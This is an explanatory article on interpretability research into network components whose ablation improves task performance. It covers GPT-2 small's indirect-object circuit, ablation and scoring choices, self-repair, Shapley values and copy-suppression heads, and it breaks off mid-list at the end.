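# Negative contributions in ablation studies: model components whose removal improves performance

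## Ablation, task scores and what a negative contribution is

In an ablation study, researchers remove one part of a trained neural network, leave the rest unchanged and measure how well the network then performs. They do this to find out which parts the network needs for a given task, and they mostly expect a removal to reduce performance or make no difference. Sometimes performance improves instead, which means the part was making a negative contribution to the task.

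Removing part of a trained network can improve its performance. This is surprising because training adjusts every weight to lower the loss, which measures how bad the network's predictions are, so one might expect it to weaken or repurpose any harmful part. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, raised the arithmetic accuracy of SmolLM3, a language model with three billion parameters, from 70.40% to 83.50% by switching off at most three attention heads, with no further training. They picked the heads on 2,000 problems and measured the gain on 1,000 others, so it is hard to attribute the result to choosing heads that happened to suit the test problems. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) reports that ablating a single head in the image encoder of CLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions, raised mean recall on a retrieval task by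 up to 1.2%. This was the best result from a search over every head, so luck may account for some of it.

Negative contributions seem odd partly because people conflate training loss with task scores. Training lowers the loss averaged over an enormous body of text, while a task score covers one narrow kind of problem. A component that lowers the loss won't necessarily raise the task score. This difference alone doesn't explain which components lower a task score, or why.

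### How a language model arrives at a prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the training text as probable as possible, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. The loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

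The model computes its probabilities from logits, one unnormalised score per token. A function called the softmax raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. Adding the same amount to every logit therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged, and the difference between two logits determines the ratio of their probabilities. If "Mary" has a logit 2 higher than "John", the model gives "Mary" *e*² ≈ 7.4 times the probability of "John", whatever the other tokens' logits are. For this reason, a common task score is the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer.

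GPT-2 and most later language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as a running sum. It starts as a numerical code for the token, and each layer reads from it and adds a result. Because no layer overwrites the stream, a later layer can erase what an earlier layer wrote only by adding the negative of it.

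Two kinds of component do the adding. An attention head moves information between positions, and its work splits into two separable parts: where it looks (the earlier positions it "attends" to, expressed as weights that sum to one) and what it writes at the current position as a result. Two heads can thus attend to the same word and write opposite things about it. An MLP layer, short for multi-layer perceptron, works on one position at a time. It reads the stream, passes what it reads through a bank of simple units called neurons, and adds the outcome back. At the end, a matrix called the unembedding turns the stream at the last position into logits:

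logits = (token embedding + sum of all head outputs + sum of all MLP outputs) × unembedding matrix

Because multiplication distributes over a sum, each component contributes its own share of every logit, called its direct effect. (A normalisation step rescales the stream just before the unembedding, so the shares hold only up to that rescaling.) The direct effect excludes a head's influence through later components that take its output as input. The total effect includes the direct path and all of these indirect ones.

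### Removing a component and scoring the result

In ablation, a component is anything one can remove by itself, such as a head, a neuron, a whole layer, a learned feature or a connection between two parts. Removing a component means replacing its output, because later layers still need some input. Zero ablation sets the output to zero. Mean ablation sets it to the component's average output over some collection of inputs. Resample ablation inserts the output that the component produced on a different input. This is usually repeated for many inputs and the effects are averaged, which *The Hydra Effect* (2023) stresses is different from inserting an average output. Zero ablation is the simplest choice, but zero is an arbitrary value, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of interpretability methods, warns that using it can disrupt the model in ways that never occur in normal operation.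 The choice of replacement can change the size of a measured effect and even its sign.

Let *M* be the intact model, *v* a component and *m* a task score with its sign set so that higher is better (a loss therefore enters with a minus in front). The contribution of *v* is

c(v) = m(M) − m(M without v)

A component's contribution is positive if the model does worse without it and negative if the model does better. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) measures a head's contribution from baseline accuracy and accuracy after ablation.

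Not all papers subtract the scores in this order, so anyone comparing results has to check the order first. Nguyen and colleagues define "ablation gain" as the ablated score minus the intact one, so their gain of 13.10 percentage points is a contribution of −13.10 for the set of heads they removed.

A small example shows the arithmetic. Suppose the right answer is "Mary", the wrong one is "John", and the task score is the logit difference. Three heads and the rest of the model write these amounts to the two logits:

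| Component | Adds to "Mary" | Adds to "John" | Adds to logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest of the model | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Head A | 3.0 | 0.5 | +2.5 |
| Head B | 0.0 | −1.0 | +1.0 |
| Head C | −1.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Total | 5.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |

Suppose also that no component reads another's output, so that zeroing a head removes only its own row. Without head A, the logit difference falls from 2.5 to 0, so c(A) = 2.5 − 0 = 2.5. Without head C, it rises to 3.5, so c(C) = 2.5 − 3.5 = −1. Removing head C raises the odds of "Mary" over "John" from about 12 to 1 to about 33 to 1. In a real network, later components do read the outputs of earlier ones and may react to an ablation, in which case the subtraction also includes the effects of those reactions.

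Head B contributes +1 even though it never raises the logit of "Mary" and only lowers that of "John". *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses nearly the same example, a component that always writes −1 to the logit of a repeated name and so adds 1 to the logit difference in favour of the other name.

### The indirect object task in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, few enough to test every head separately. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how the model handles one narrow task, indirect object identification (IOI). Given the opening "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should choose "Mary" as the next word. One simple way to solve the task is to list the names so far, remove the one that occurs twice, and output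 the one that remains. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects.

Over 100,000 such sentences, the mean logit difference between the right and the wrong name was 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of cases. The mean probability of the right name was only 49%. A logit difference of 3.56 corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, so the wrong name gets very little probability, and most of the rest is on tokens that are neither name.

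To find the heads responsible, Wang and colleagues replaced head outputs with outputs from matching sentences that contain three unrelated names. The replacements keep the grammar but remove the information about which name repeats. They found 26 heads and sorted them into seven classes. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero. The "S" in S-inhibition stands for the subject, here "John".

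| Class | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the position after it |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Signal at the second "John" that the name has occurred before |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Signal the same repetition, using the output of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry that signal to the end of the sentence and reduce the name mover heads' attention to "John" |
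| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to a name and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over from the name mover heads after their removal |

The two negative name mover heads reduce the logit difference between the right and wrong answers. When Wang and colleagues removed the heads' direct effect on the logits, this difference rose.

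### Redundant, backup and inhibitory components

Redundant components can be mistaken for ones with a negative contribution. Their contribution is near zero because something else does the same work, so a noisy measurement may come out slightly negative. Kadem and Zheng (2026) point out in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that when two components duplicate each other, removing either one has a small effect, but removing both has a large one. The MLP layers of GPT-2 small show a similar pattern on the IOI task. Knocking out any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but when Wang and colleagues knocked out all of them after the first, the logit difference fell to −1.1, which puts "John" ahead of "Mary" on average. This does not prove duplication, because many small, separate contributions could add up to the same result. Still, a contribution near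 zero is only weak evidence that a component is idle.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) defines backup heads as heads that respond to the ablation of another head by imitating what it did. Wang and colleagues discovered them unexpectedly when they removed all three name mover heads, which write the answer. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had started to copy "Mary" in their place. A backup head can look redundant because ablating it in the intact model may change very little, but unlike a redundant head, it changes its behaviour when another head is removed. This compensation, called self-repair, also makes the name mover heads look less important than they are.

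An inhibitory component that helps the task is the easiest kind to misclassify, because "inhibits" and "contributes negatively" sound like the same thing. A component is inhibitory if it reduces some other quantity inside the model, whereas its contribution is negative only if removing it raises the task score. The S-inhibition heads' only role in the IOI task is to suppress attention to the wrong name, so their contribution is positive. When Wang and colleagues replaced the signal that these four heads send to the name mover heads, attention to the first "John" went up, attention to "Mary" went down, and the logit difference dropped.

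A harsher test replaced the output of the four S-inhibition heads with their output on sentences in which "Mary" gives and "John" receives. The logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, almost a full reversal. Because the replacement supplies the opposite information instead of none, it exaggerates the effect of simply removing the heads. Wang and colleagues made a fairer comparison by ablating every attention head outside the 26. Removing the four S-inhibition heads as well left a logit difference of 0.24, while removing the two negative name mover heads instead left 4.07. The logit difference with all 26 heads intact lies between these values, so the two groups of "suppressing" heads have contributions of opposite sign.

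Inhibition can also help in tasks that don't involve names. In a transformer trained on a digit-placement puzzle, *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes a head that lowers the logits of digits already present in a column and raises the logits of absent ones. If the rules forbid repeating a digit within a column, the head suppresses wrong answers. It therefore probably contributes positively, but this has not been demonstrated, because the evidence is about logits rather than puzzles solved. Conversely, a head that only raises logits will have a negative contribution if it raises the wrong ones.

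McDougall and colleagues use "negative heads" for attention heads that mainly reduce the model's confidence in particular tokens, so the term does not refer to the sign of a head's contribution. Head 10.7 fits their definition and also has a negative contribution on IOI. On ordinary text, however, it lowers the model's loss, so its contribution is positive when the score is minus the loss. A component's contribution depends on the task score, so calling its contribution negative is incomplete without naming the score.

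Researchers have proposed several reasons why a trained network would contain components with a truly negative contribution to some task. One is that the component tempers overconfident predictions, which lowers performance on tasks where the confident prediction is right. Wang and colleagues speculated that their two heads "hedge" in this way. Another, which Nguyen and colleagues work out in a simplified model, is that the component serves a different task that conflicts with the one under test. A third is that different signals may have to share directions in the residual stream, because a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, as Elhage and colleagues note. A component could then disturb a task merely because its output overlaps with a signal used for the task.

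## How the sign depends on the score, the replacement value and the rest of the network

Researchers have to establish that a component hurts a task before asking why. The same head in the same model can have a positive contribution in one experiment and a negative one in another if the experiments use different task scores, replace the head's output with different values, or differ in whether later components can react to the change.

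### The task score

The logit difference depends only on the logits of two tokens. If a component adds the same amount to the logits of "Mary" and "John", its contribution is zero, even if the model would rarely produce a name without it. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, count this as an advantage, because such a component promotes names in general and does nothing specific to the IOI task. The probability of the right answer depends on the logit of every token in the vocabulary, so a component's contribution can be positive by one score and negative by the other.

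In a sentence on which GPT-2 small performs exactly at its IOI average, "Mary" has a probability of 49% and a logit 3.56 above that of "John", so "John" has a probability of about 1.4% and all other tokens share the remaining 49.6%. If a head lowers the logit of "Mary" by 0.5 and that of "John" by 1.5, removing it reduces the logit difference to 2.56, so its contribution to the logit difference is +1. Removing the head also raises both names' logits relative to all other tokens. The probability of "Mary" therefore rises to about 59%, and the head's contribution to that probability is −0.10. Both results are correct, because the head increases the lead of "Mary" over "John" but makes both names less probable.

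Accuracy is a coarser score, because an ablation affects it only by changing which answer comes first. GPT-2 small already ranks the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of IOI sentences, so removing a negative name mover head can raise this figure by at most 0.7 percentage points, however much it raises the logit difference. There is more room for improvement under a stricter definition of accuracy. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, reports an accuracy of 92% on its own set of IOI sentences when GPT-2 small generates its answer freely. SmolLM3 could gain 13 points in arithmetic from the removal of three heads only because the intact model got almost 30% of the problems wrong.

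The loss penalises confident mistakes more heavily than probability or accuracy does. Suppose a model answers ten questions. With a certain head in place, it gives the right answer a probability of 0.80 on nine of them and 0.20 on the tenth, where it ranks a wrong answer first. Without the head, it is more confident on every question, and these probabilities become 0.90 and 0.02.

| Task score | Intact model | Head removed | Contribution of the head |
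|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probability of the right answer | 0.740 | 0.812 | −0.072 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Minus the mean loss | −0.362 | −0.486 | +0.124 |

The head is harmful, irrelevant or helpful depending on the row. Averaging the probabilities makes the nine small gains outweigh the one drop, from 0.20 to 0.02. The loss uses the logarithm of each probability, which makes that drop outweigh all nine gains combined.

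Researchers also use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. In ablation studies they usually compare the ablated model's predictions with the intact model's, without reference to the right answer. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that no ablated model can beat the intact one on this score, because the intact model's divergence from itself is zero. No component can therefore have a negative contribution. Any component whose removal changes the predictions counts as important, whether it was moving the model towards the right answer or away from it.

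Li and Janson nevertheless prefer the KL divergence, partly because a model's full distribution over next tokens carries much more information than the single token that came next in a text. They also prefer it because they want to explain what the model does, including whatever makes it worse at the task. They imagine a model that computes a nearly optimal answer and then adds noise, which changes its individual predictions but leaves its average loss the same. An explanation could leave out this noise if it were scored against the right answers, but not if it were scored by the KL divergence.

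A task score can also hide a negative component when the score is already close to its lowest or highest possible value. Zhang and Nanda found this with activation patching, which in their version restores components instead of removing them. They ran GPT-2 small on a normal IOI sentence and stored the outputs of its heads. They then ran it on a corrupted sentence in which the second "John" was replaced with "Mary", making "John" the right answer. Finally, they reran the corrupted sentence with one head's stored output put back. Restoring a helpful head should move the prediction back towards "Mary", and restoring a negative head should move it further away. They counted a head as detected if its effect, averaged over 500 sentences, was at least two standard deviations from the mean effect of all heads.

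With the logit difference as the score, Zhang and Nanda detected both negative name mover heads, 10.7 and 11.10. With the probability of "Mary", they missed 11.10. That probability averaged only 0.03 on the corrupted sentences, and since a probability can't fall below zero, no head could have an effect below −0.03. The threshold for detection was −0.027, and head 11.10 came out at −0.022. They then corrupted the sentences more severely by replacing all the names with unrelated ones. The probability of "Mary" dropped to 0.0005 and they detected neither head, although the logit difference still worked. (The KL divergence also picked out both heads in the first experiment. Restoring a head starts from a corrupted run, which is already some distance from the normal one, so the distance can grow as well as shrink.)

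Zhang and Nanda therefore advise against using probability as the score. They did not test ablation, and their result doesn't carry over directly to it. When researchers ablate a head during a normal IOI run, the probability of "Mary" starts at 49% and can rise or fall a long way, whereas accuracy has too little room to change.

### The replacement value

A component's contribution also depends on what takes the place of its output. The simplest case is a head whose output no later component reads. Its contribution to the logit difference is then

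contribution = what the head adds on this input − what the replacement adds

Suppose the right answer to every question in the task is "yes", the chosen wrong answer is "no", and the head adds 0.5 to the logit difference on each question. On ordinary text it pushes towards "yes" by 2 on average, and on questions with the answer "no" it adds −3.

| Replacement | What the replacement adds | Contribution of the head |
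|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | +0.5 |
| Average output on ordinary text | +2 | −1.5 |
| Average output on the task's own questions | +0.5 | 0 |
| Output on a question with the answer "no" | −3 | +3.5 |

The head does the same thing in every row. Zero ablation compares it with a head that writes nothing. Mean ablation over ordinary text compares it with its own usual behaviour, and since it pushes towards "yes" less than usual on these questions, it appears harmful. Averaging over the task's own questions preserves whatever the head does equally on all of them, so here the ablation has no effect. This is why Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so averaging over them would have preserved the signal that a name was repeated.

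In a real network, later components take the replacement value as input, and it can itself lower performance. Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which an ablation lowers performance: deletion, which removes information about the input that later components needed, and spoofing, which inserts misleading information. The inserted output may fit a different input, so that the model treats the current input as if it were that one. It may also conflict with the outputs of the remaining components, which gives later layers a combination that never occurred in training.

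Li and Janson illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. If the component's information is deleted, the model should give each answer a probability of 50%, for a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If the component's output is instead replaced with its output on the other input, the model gives the wrong answer a probability of 100% and the loss is infinite. The component carried the same information in both cases, and the entire gap between the losses comes from spoofing.

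Spoofing usually makes the ablated model perform worse, so contributions look more positive than they should. A component that mildly hurts the task could therefore appear helpful, because the replacement harms performance more than removing the component improves it.

To minimize spoofing, Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which replaces the component's output with the constant that keeps the ablated model's predictions as close as possible to the intact model's. They find this constant by starting from the component's mean output and improving it with gradient descent. No replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage. Zero and mean ablation each insert one particular constant, so they do at least as much damage as the best one. Resample ablation inserts a different value each time, so its average damage is an average over constants that are each at least as damaging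 as the best one.

Li and Janson compared the methods on the IOI task for all 156 heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. All four methods delete all the component's information about the particular input, so they attribute the excess damage entirely to spoofing. If they are right, most of the damage from zero ablation on this task comes from inserting the zero. Their experiment can't show how often the sign changes, because they measured damage by KL divergence from the intact model, which never shows an improvement.

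The argument for optimal ablation also works if one chooses the constant that gives the highest task score instead of the one that best matches the intact model. If a component's contribution is positive even against this constant, it is positive against every replacement that carries no information about the input. A negative contribution is weaker evidence that the component is harmful, because the constant may itself push towards the right answers. In the yes-or-no task above, a constant that strongly favoured "yes" would raise the logit difference on every question and make any head it replaced look harmful. Li and Janson acknowledge a related weakness in the original version, where an optimised constant might activate a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use for the task.

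Zhang and Nanda saw the sign itself reverse when they changed how they corrupted the input. Head 0.10 is a duplicate token head, a type that Wang and colleagues' evidence shows to be helpful. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted sentences by swapping one name for another, head 0.10 never appeared harmful. When they instead kept the name and added strong random noise to its token embedding, restoring the head's normal output lowered performance, clearly on probability and KL divergence and less so on the logit difference.

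The negative sign is probably an artefact. Head 0.10 is in the first layer, so it reads the noisy embedding directly, and its usual attention to the first "John" largely disappeared. The noise also disrupted components much later in the network. On normal sentences, the name mover heads give "Mary" an average of 0.58 of their attention, but with noise they attend almost equally to "Mary" (0.26) and "John" (0.21). Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered all of the lost logit difference after a name swap, but only about half after noise. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, but it fits the idea that noise puts the network into a state unlike those it was trained on, where a component's sign may differ from its sign in normal operation.

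The replacement matters just as much when researchers remove many components at once. To test whether a circuit explains a task, they ablate everything outside it and measure its faithfulness, often as the percentage of the whole model's logit difference that remains. Wang and colleagues obtained 87% for their IOI circuit. A value above 100% would mean that ablating the rest of the network raised the logit difference, so those components would have a negative contribution as a group.

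Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, evaluated the same IOI circuit in several reasonable ways and obtained results from below 0% to above 100%. They used either mean or resample ablation, removed either components' entire outputs or only individual connections between them, and did so either at all positions in the sentence or only at those where the circuit did not include the component. Resample ablation gave lower values than mean ablation, and ablating at all positions gave lower values than ablating at selected ones. The median was well above 100% when they ablated individual connections at selected positions, the combination they consider closest to what Wang and colleagues had claimed. Whether the rest of GPT-2 small helps or hurts on the IOI task therefore depends on methodological choices that are easy to overlook.

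Miller and colleagues got substantially higher percentages when they computed a percentage for each sentence and then averaged the percentages than when they averaged the logit differences first, as Wang and colleagues had done. Faithfulness also rose as they used more sentences to compute the mean for mean ablation. Percentages for single sentences varied enormously, and some were in the tens of thousands, probably because the whole model's logit difference on those sentences was close to zero, which makes any ratio to it very large. A few extreme cases can therefore make an average contribution negative.

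Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation method helps to define the task. Zero ablation removes everything a component writes, including the information that a name should come next. Mean ablation over similar sentences keeps that information, because the sentences all share it, and removes only what differs between them. A component that helps the model predict that a name comes next may therefore have a positive contribution under zero ablation and none under mean ablation. Mueller and colleagues make the same point about resample ablation on IOI. If the replacement comes from a sentence with a random name in place of one of the originals, the experiment tests whether the model scores the right name higher than a random one.

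### Direct effects, total effects and self-repair

Researchers can separate a component's direct effect from its total effect by holding the outputs of later components fixed and changing only the component's own contribution to the logits.

Wang and colleagues did this with path patching. They ran the model on an IOI sentence and replaced one head's output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names, but only along the paths from that head to the logits. The other attention heads still received the head's original output. The paths could run through later MLP layers, so what they called a direct effect is slightly broader than the component's own share of the logits. They identified the name mover heads, which have a positive effect, and the two negative name mover heads. The S-inhibition heads look unimportant by this measure because they affect the answer only through the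 name mover heads.

The relation between the two effects is simple. Let *d* be a component's direct effect on the task score, and let *r* be the amount by which later components raise the score in response to the component's removal. Then

contribution = *d* − *r*

If later components don't respond to the ablation, the contribution equals the direct effect. If they make up for part of the loss, the contribution is smaller than the direct effect, and if they make up for all of it, the contribution is zero. If they overcompensate, the contribution is negative, even though the component's own output favours the right answer.

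The three name mover heads in GPT-2 small come close to the second case. They have the largest positive direct effects of any heads, yet knocking out all three reduced the logit difference by only 5%. After the knockout, Wang and colleagues selected eight backup name mover heads by the strength of their direct effects. In the intact model, four of these closely resemble name mover heads, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one mostly copies the first "John", and one seems to copy the subjects of clauses. The negative name mover heads also help compensate for the knockout, because they have less to suppress once the name mover heads no longer promote "Mary".

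Training can change which heads act as backups. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small on IOI sentences. After three passes through the data, the former backup head 10.10 behaved like a name mover head in the intact model, and its direct effect on the logits had risen from 0.4 to 1.8.

Wang and colleagues suspected that GPT-2 small had developed its backups because of dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network at each step, so that the network learns to work without them. *The Hydra Effect* reports the same kind of compensation in language models trained without dropout, where ablating one attention layer caused another layer to compensate. Dropout may still encourage self-repair, but it can't be the only cause.

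Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair outside narrow tasks such as IOI. They ablated individual attention heads in models of several families and sizes and measured the effects across the full range of the models' training text. On average, later components compensated only partly, so a head's average contribution should have the same sign as its direct effect but be smaller. The amount of repair varied widely between prompts, and on some it exceeded the original effect. On those prompts, a head whose own output favoured the right token would have a negative contribution. A sign measured on a handful of prompts is therefore much less reliable than one measured on a broad sample.

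Rushing and Nanda identified two mechanisms that contribute to self-repair. The first is the normalisation step just before the unembedding, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. If removing a head makes the stream smaller, the step divides by a smaller number, so everything left in the stream has a larger effect on the logits. Suppose the logit difference is 4 and a head supplies 1 of it. Removing the head leaves 3, but if the size of the stream also falls from 10 to 8, the normalisation scales the 3 up by 10/8, to 3.75. The head's measured contribution is then only 0.25, although no other component has changed its output.

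The same arithmetic can give a negative contribution to a component that writes no information about the answer. If the head in this example contributed nothing to the logit difference but still increased the size of the stream by the same amount, removing it would raise the logit difference from 4 to 5. The normalisation rescales all logits together, so their ranking and the accuracy would not change. Researchers can rule out this explanation by fixing the normalisation at its original value and repeating the measurement.

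In the second mechanism, a small number of neurons in later MLP layers normally erase part of what an earlier head has written. When the head is removed, these neurons erase less, which offsets part of the effect of removing it. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. It resembles a second finding of *The Hydra Effect*, that late MLP layers tend to lower the logit of whichever token is currently the model's top prediction. If the size of this reduction depends on how much earlier layers raise that token's logit, weakening an earlier layer would also make the reduction smaller. Removing such an MLP layer should raise the task score when the top prediction is right and lower it when the top prediction is wrong.

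Nobody has established why models repair themselves. Rushing and Nanda speculate that the cause is iterative inference, in which each layer moves the current prediction a little closer to the final one. Later layers would then correct any shortfall in the prediction, including one caused by ablation.

Which effect to measure depends on the purpose. Removing a component permanently calls for the total effect, because later components will react in the altered model too, while finding out what a component writes calls for the direct effect. Papers cause confusion when they measure one effect and describe the other.

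### Shapley values

Removing one component from the intact network measures its effect while all the others are present. If components compensate for each other or suppress each other, that effect may be quite different when some of the others are absent. The Shapley value accounts for all these cases. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its members.

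To apply it to a network, let *v*(*S*) be the task score when only the components in the set *S* are intact and all the others are ablated. The Shapley value of component *i*, in a network with *n* components, is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set *S* that does not contain *i*, and |*S*| is the number of components in it. The second bracket is the change in score from adding *i* to *S*. The first bracket is a weight. One can think of starting with everything ablated and restoring the components one at a time in random order. The weight is then the probability that exactly the components in *S* are in place just before *i*. The Shapley value is therefore the average improvement that comes from restoring *i*, over all possible orders. The Shapley values of all components add up to the score of the intact network minus the score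 with everything ablated.

In a hypothetical network with three components, A and B both supply the right answer, and N is a suppressor. Without N, the score is 1 whether A, B or both are present. N subtracts 0.5 only when A is present, so the intact network scores 0.5.

Ablating one component at a time gives these contributions:

- Without A, B still supplies the answer and N has nothing to respond to. The score rises to 1, so the contribution of A is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5.
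- Without B, A supplies the answer and N still subtracts 0.5. The score stays at 0.5, so the contribution of B is 0.
- Without N, the score rises to 1, so the contribution of N is −0.5.

By this measure, A is as harmful as the suppressor, B is useless, and no component helps. The six possible orders of restoring the components lead to a different conclusion.

| Order of restoring | Change from A | Change from B | Change from N |
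|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, N | +1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| A, N, B | +1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| B, A, N | 0 | +1 | −0.5 |
| B, N, A | −0.5 | +1 | 0 |
| N, A, B | +0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| N, B, A | −0.5 | +1 | 0 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **+0.25** | **+0.5** | **−0.25** |

The three values add up to 0.5, the score of the intact network. A now has a positive value, because it supplies the right answer whenever B hasn't been added yet. It looked harmful under single ablation only because B could fully replace it and its presence triggers N. B gets the highest value, since it supplies the answer without triggering anything. N's value is half its contribution under single ablation, because in half of the orders N comes before A and has nothing to suppress.

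A, B and N play roles similar to those of the name mover heads, their backups and the negative name mover heads. But knocking out A improves the score, whereas knocking out the name mover heads still lowered the logit difference slightly.

Li and Janson note that researchers choose an ablation method before using Shapley values to combine the results, so every *v*(*S*) still depends on the replacement value as well as the task score. The 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small form about 2 × 10⁴³ different sets, so researchers can only estimate Shapley values from a sample of the orders in which heads can be added. They have used such estimates, for example, to choose which heads to prune from multilingual models.

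A more basic objection is that Shapley values average over damaged networks that are never used in practice. The network people use contains A, B and N, and A lowers its score. A's value of +0.25 comes from cases in which B is missing, but B is always present in the network people use. The formula also gives every size of *S* the same total weight. For a model with 144 heads, half of the weight falls on networks in which at least half of the other heads are missing. Many of those networks may be unable to do the task, and their outputs may depend more on the ablation method than on the head.

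The usual reply is that single ablation also compares the intact network with one that never runs in normal operation. Li and Janson argue that almost any intervention inside a network creates an unnatural state, because the values of its components are so closely tied together. For example, one can nearly always work out a neuron's value from the others in its layer, so changing it alone produces a combination that would hardly ever occur normally. On this view, learning how components interact requires examining damaged networks, and refusing to examine them means mistaking A for a harmful part.

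The reply is right that single ablation has the problem too, but the problem gets worse as more components are removed, since each replacement adds its own spoofing. The two measures also serve different purposes. The −0.5 is the right guide for deciding whether to delete A from this network, because deleting it raises the score to 1, but it would be wrong to conclude from the −0.5 that A works against the right answer.

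A few extra ablations can often reveal such a case without the full average. If N is already removed, removing A changes nothing, so A's contribution is 0. It is +0.5 if B is already removed, and +1 if both B and N are. A's contribution is negative only when B is present to replace A and N is present to react to it.

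## Attention heads that suppress copied words

The best-understood components with a negative contribution are heads 10.7 and 11.10 in GPT-2 small, the negative name mover heads, which lower the logit of "Mary" on the IOI task. Wang and colleagues tested whether the heads do this to names in general, using a measure called the copy score. They took the model's internal representation of a name, calculated what a head would write if it attended only to that name, and checked whether the name was among the five tokens whose logits the head would raise most. This was true in more than 95% of cases for each of the three name mover heads. For the negative name mover heads, they flipped the sign of the head's output, so that the score measures how often the name is among the five tokens whose logits the head would lower most. The score was 98%, compared with 12% for an average head.

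Wang and colleagues guessed that the heads limit the model's loss when it predicts the wrong word, but they studied only sentences in which the correct next word is always a name that appeared earlier. McDougall and colleagues examined head 10.7 on OpenWebText, an open reproduction of the web text that GPT-2 was trained on. They found that the head lowers the logits of almost all kinds of words, and that this improves the model's predictions on average.

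### How copy suppression works

McDougall and colleagues call the head's main behaviour copy suppression. Their example is the phrase "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war".

1. Earlier layers predict that the next word is "love", which has already occurred in the phrase.
2. At the position of "and", head 10.7 attends back to "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love".

The probability of "war" rises as a result, although the head does not directly promote it. The same happens in ordinary web text. After "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", earlier layers predict a second "Adobe". The head makes that prediction less likely, which raises the probability of the correct continuation, "passwords".

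To see how typical such cases are, McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5% of predictions that the head improved most, which account for half of its total benefit. They counted a prediction as copy suppression if a word from the text was among the ten most likely next tokens before the head acted, among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten tokens it suppressed most. Of the sampled predictions, 80% met all three conditions, but this doesn't show what the head does on other predictions.

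### Evidence from the weights

A head's behaviour on a sample of text might depend on the sample, so McDougall and colleagues also looked for copy suppression in the head's weights. The OV circuit, a product of weight matrices, determines what the head outputs when it attends to a token. They calculated this output for every token in GPT-2 small's vocabulary. In 84.70% of cases, the token itself was among the ten that the head would suppress most, and in 98.86% it was among the most suppressed 5% of the vocabulary. On real text, when the head gave an earlier token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten most suppressed 78.24% of the time.

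The exceptions are mostly function words such as "of", "the" and "their". The head also suppresses words closely related to the one it attends to. When it attends to "prisons", for example, it may suppress "prison" more strongly than "prisons".

Another product of matrices, the QK circuit, determines where the head attends. McDougall and colleagues tested whether predicting a word makes the head attend to earlier occurrences of that word. They simulated a residual stream that predicts exactly one token and calculated how strongly the head would then attend to each token in the vocabulary. For 95.72% of predicted tokens, the head would attend most strongly to the same token.

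The head seems to respond specifically to predictions. The match could have arisen just because GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to encode input tokens and to produce logits, which makes its code for predicting "love" similar to its code for reading "love". To test this, McDougall and colleagues repeated the calculation, replacing the code for a predicted word with the code for a word the model has just read, and found a much weaker match.

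### How much of the head this explains

McDougall and colleagues then measured how much of head 10.7's effect on ordinary text is copy suppression. They removed everything the head does except copy suppression and compared the damage with that of removing its direct effect entirely. The partial ablation has two parts:

- It keeps what the head writes about the 5% of earlier tokens that the model, at that point, considers most likely to come next. It replaces what the head writes about all other tokens with an average.
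- From what remains, it keeps only the part that lowers the logit of the token the head is attending to.

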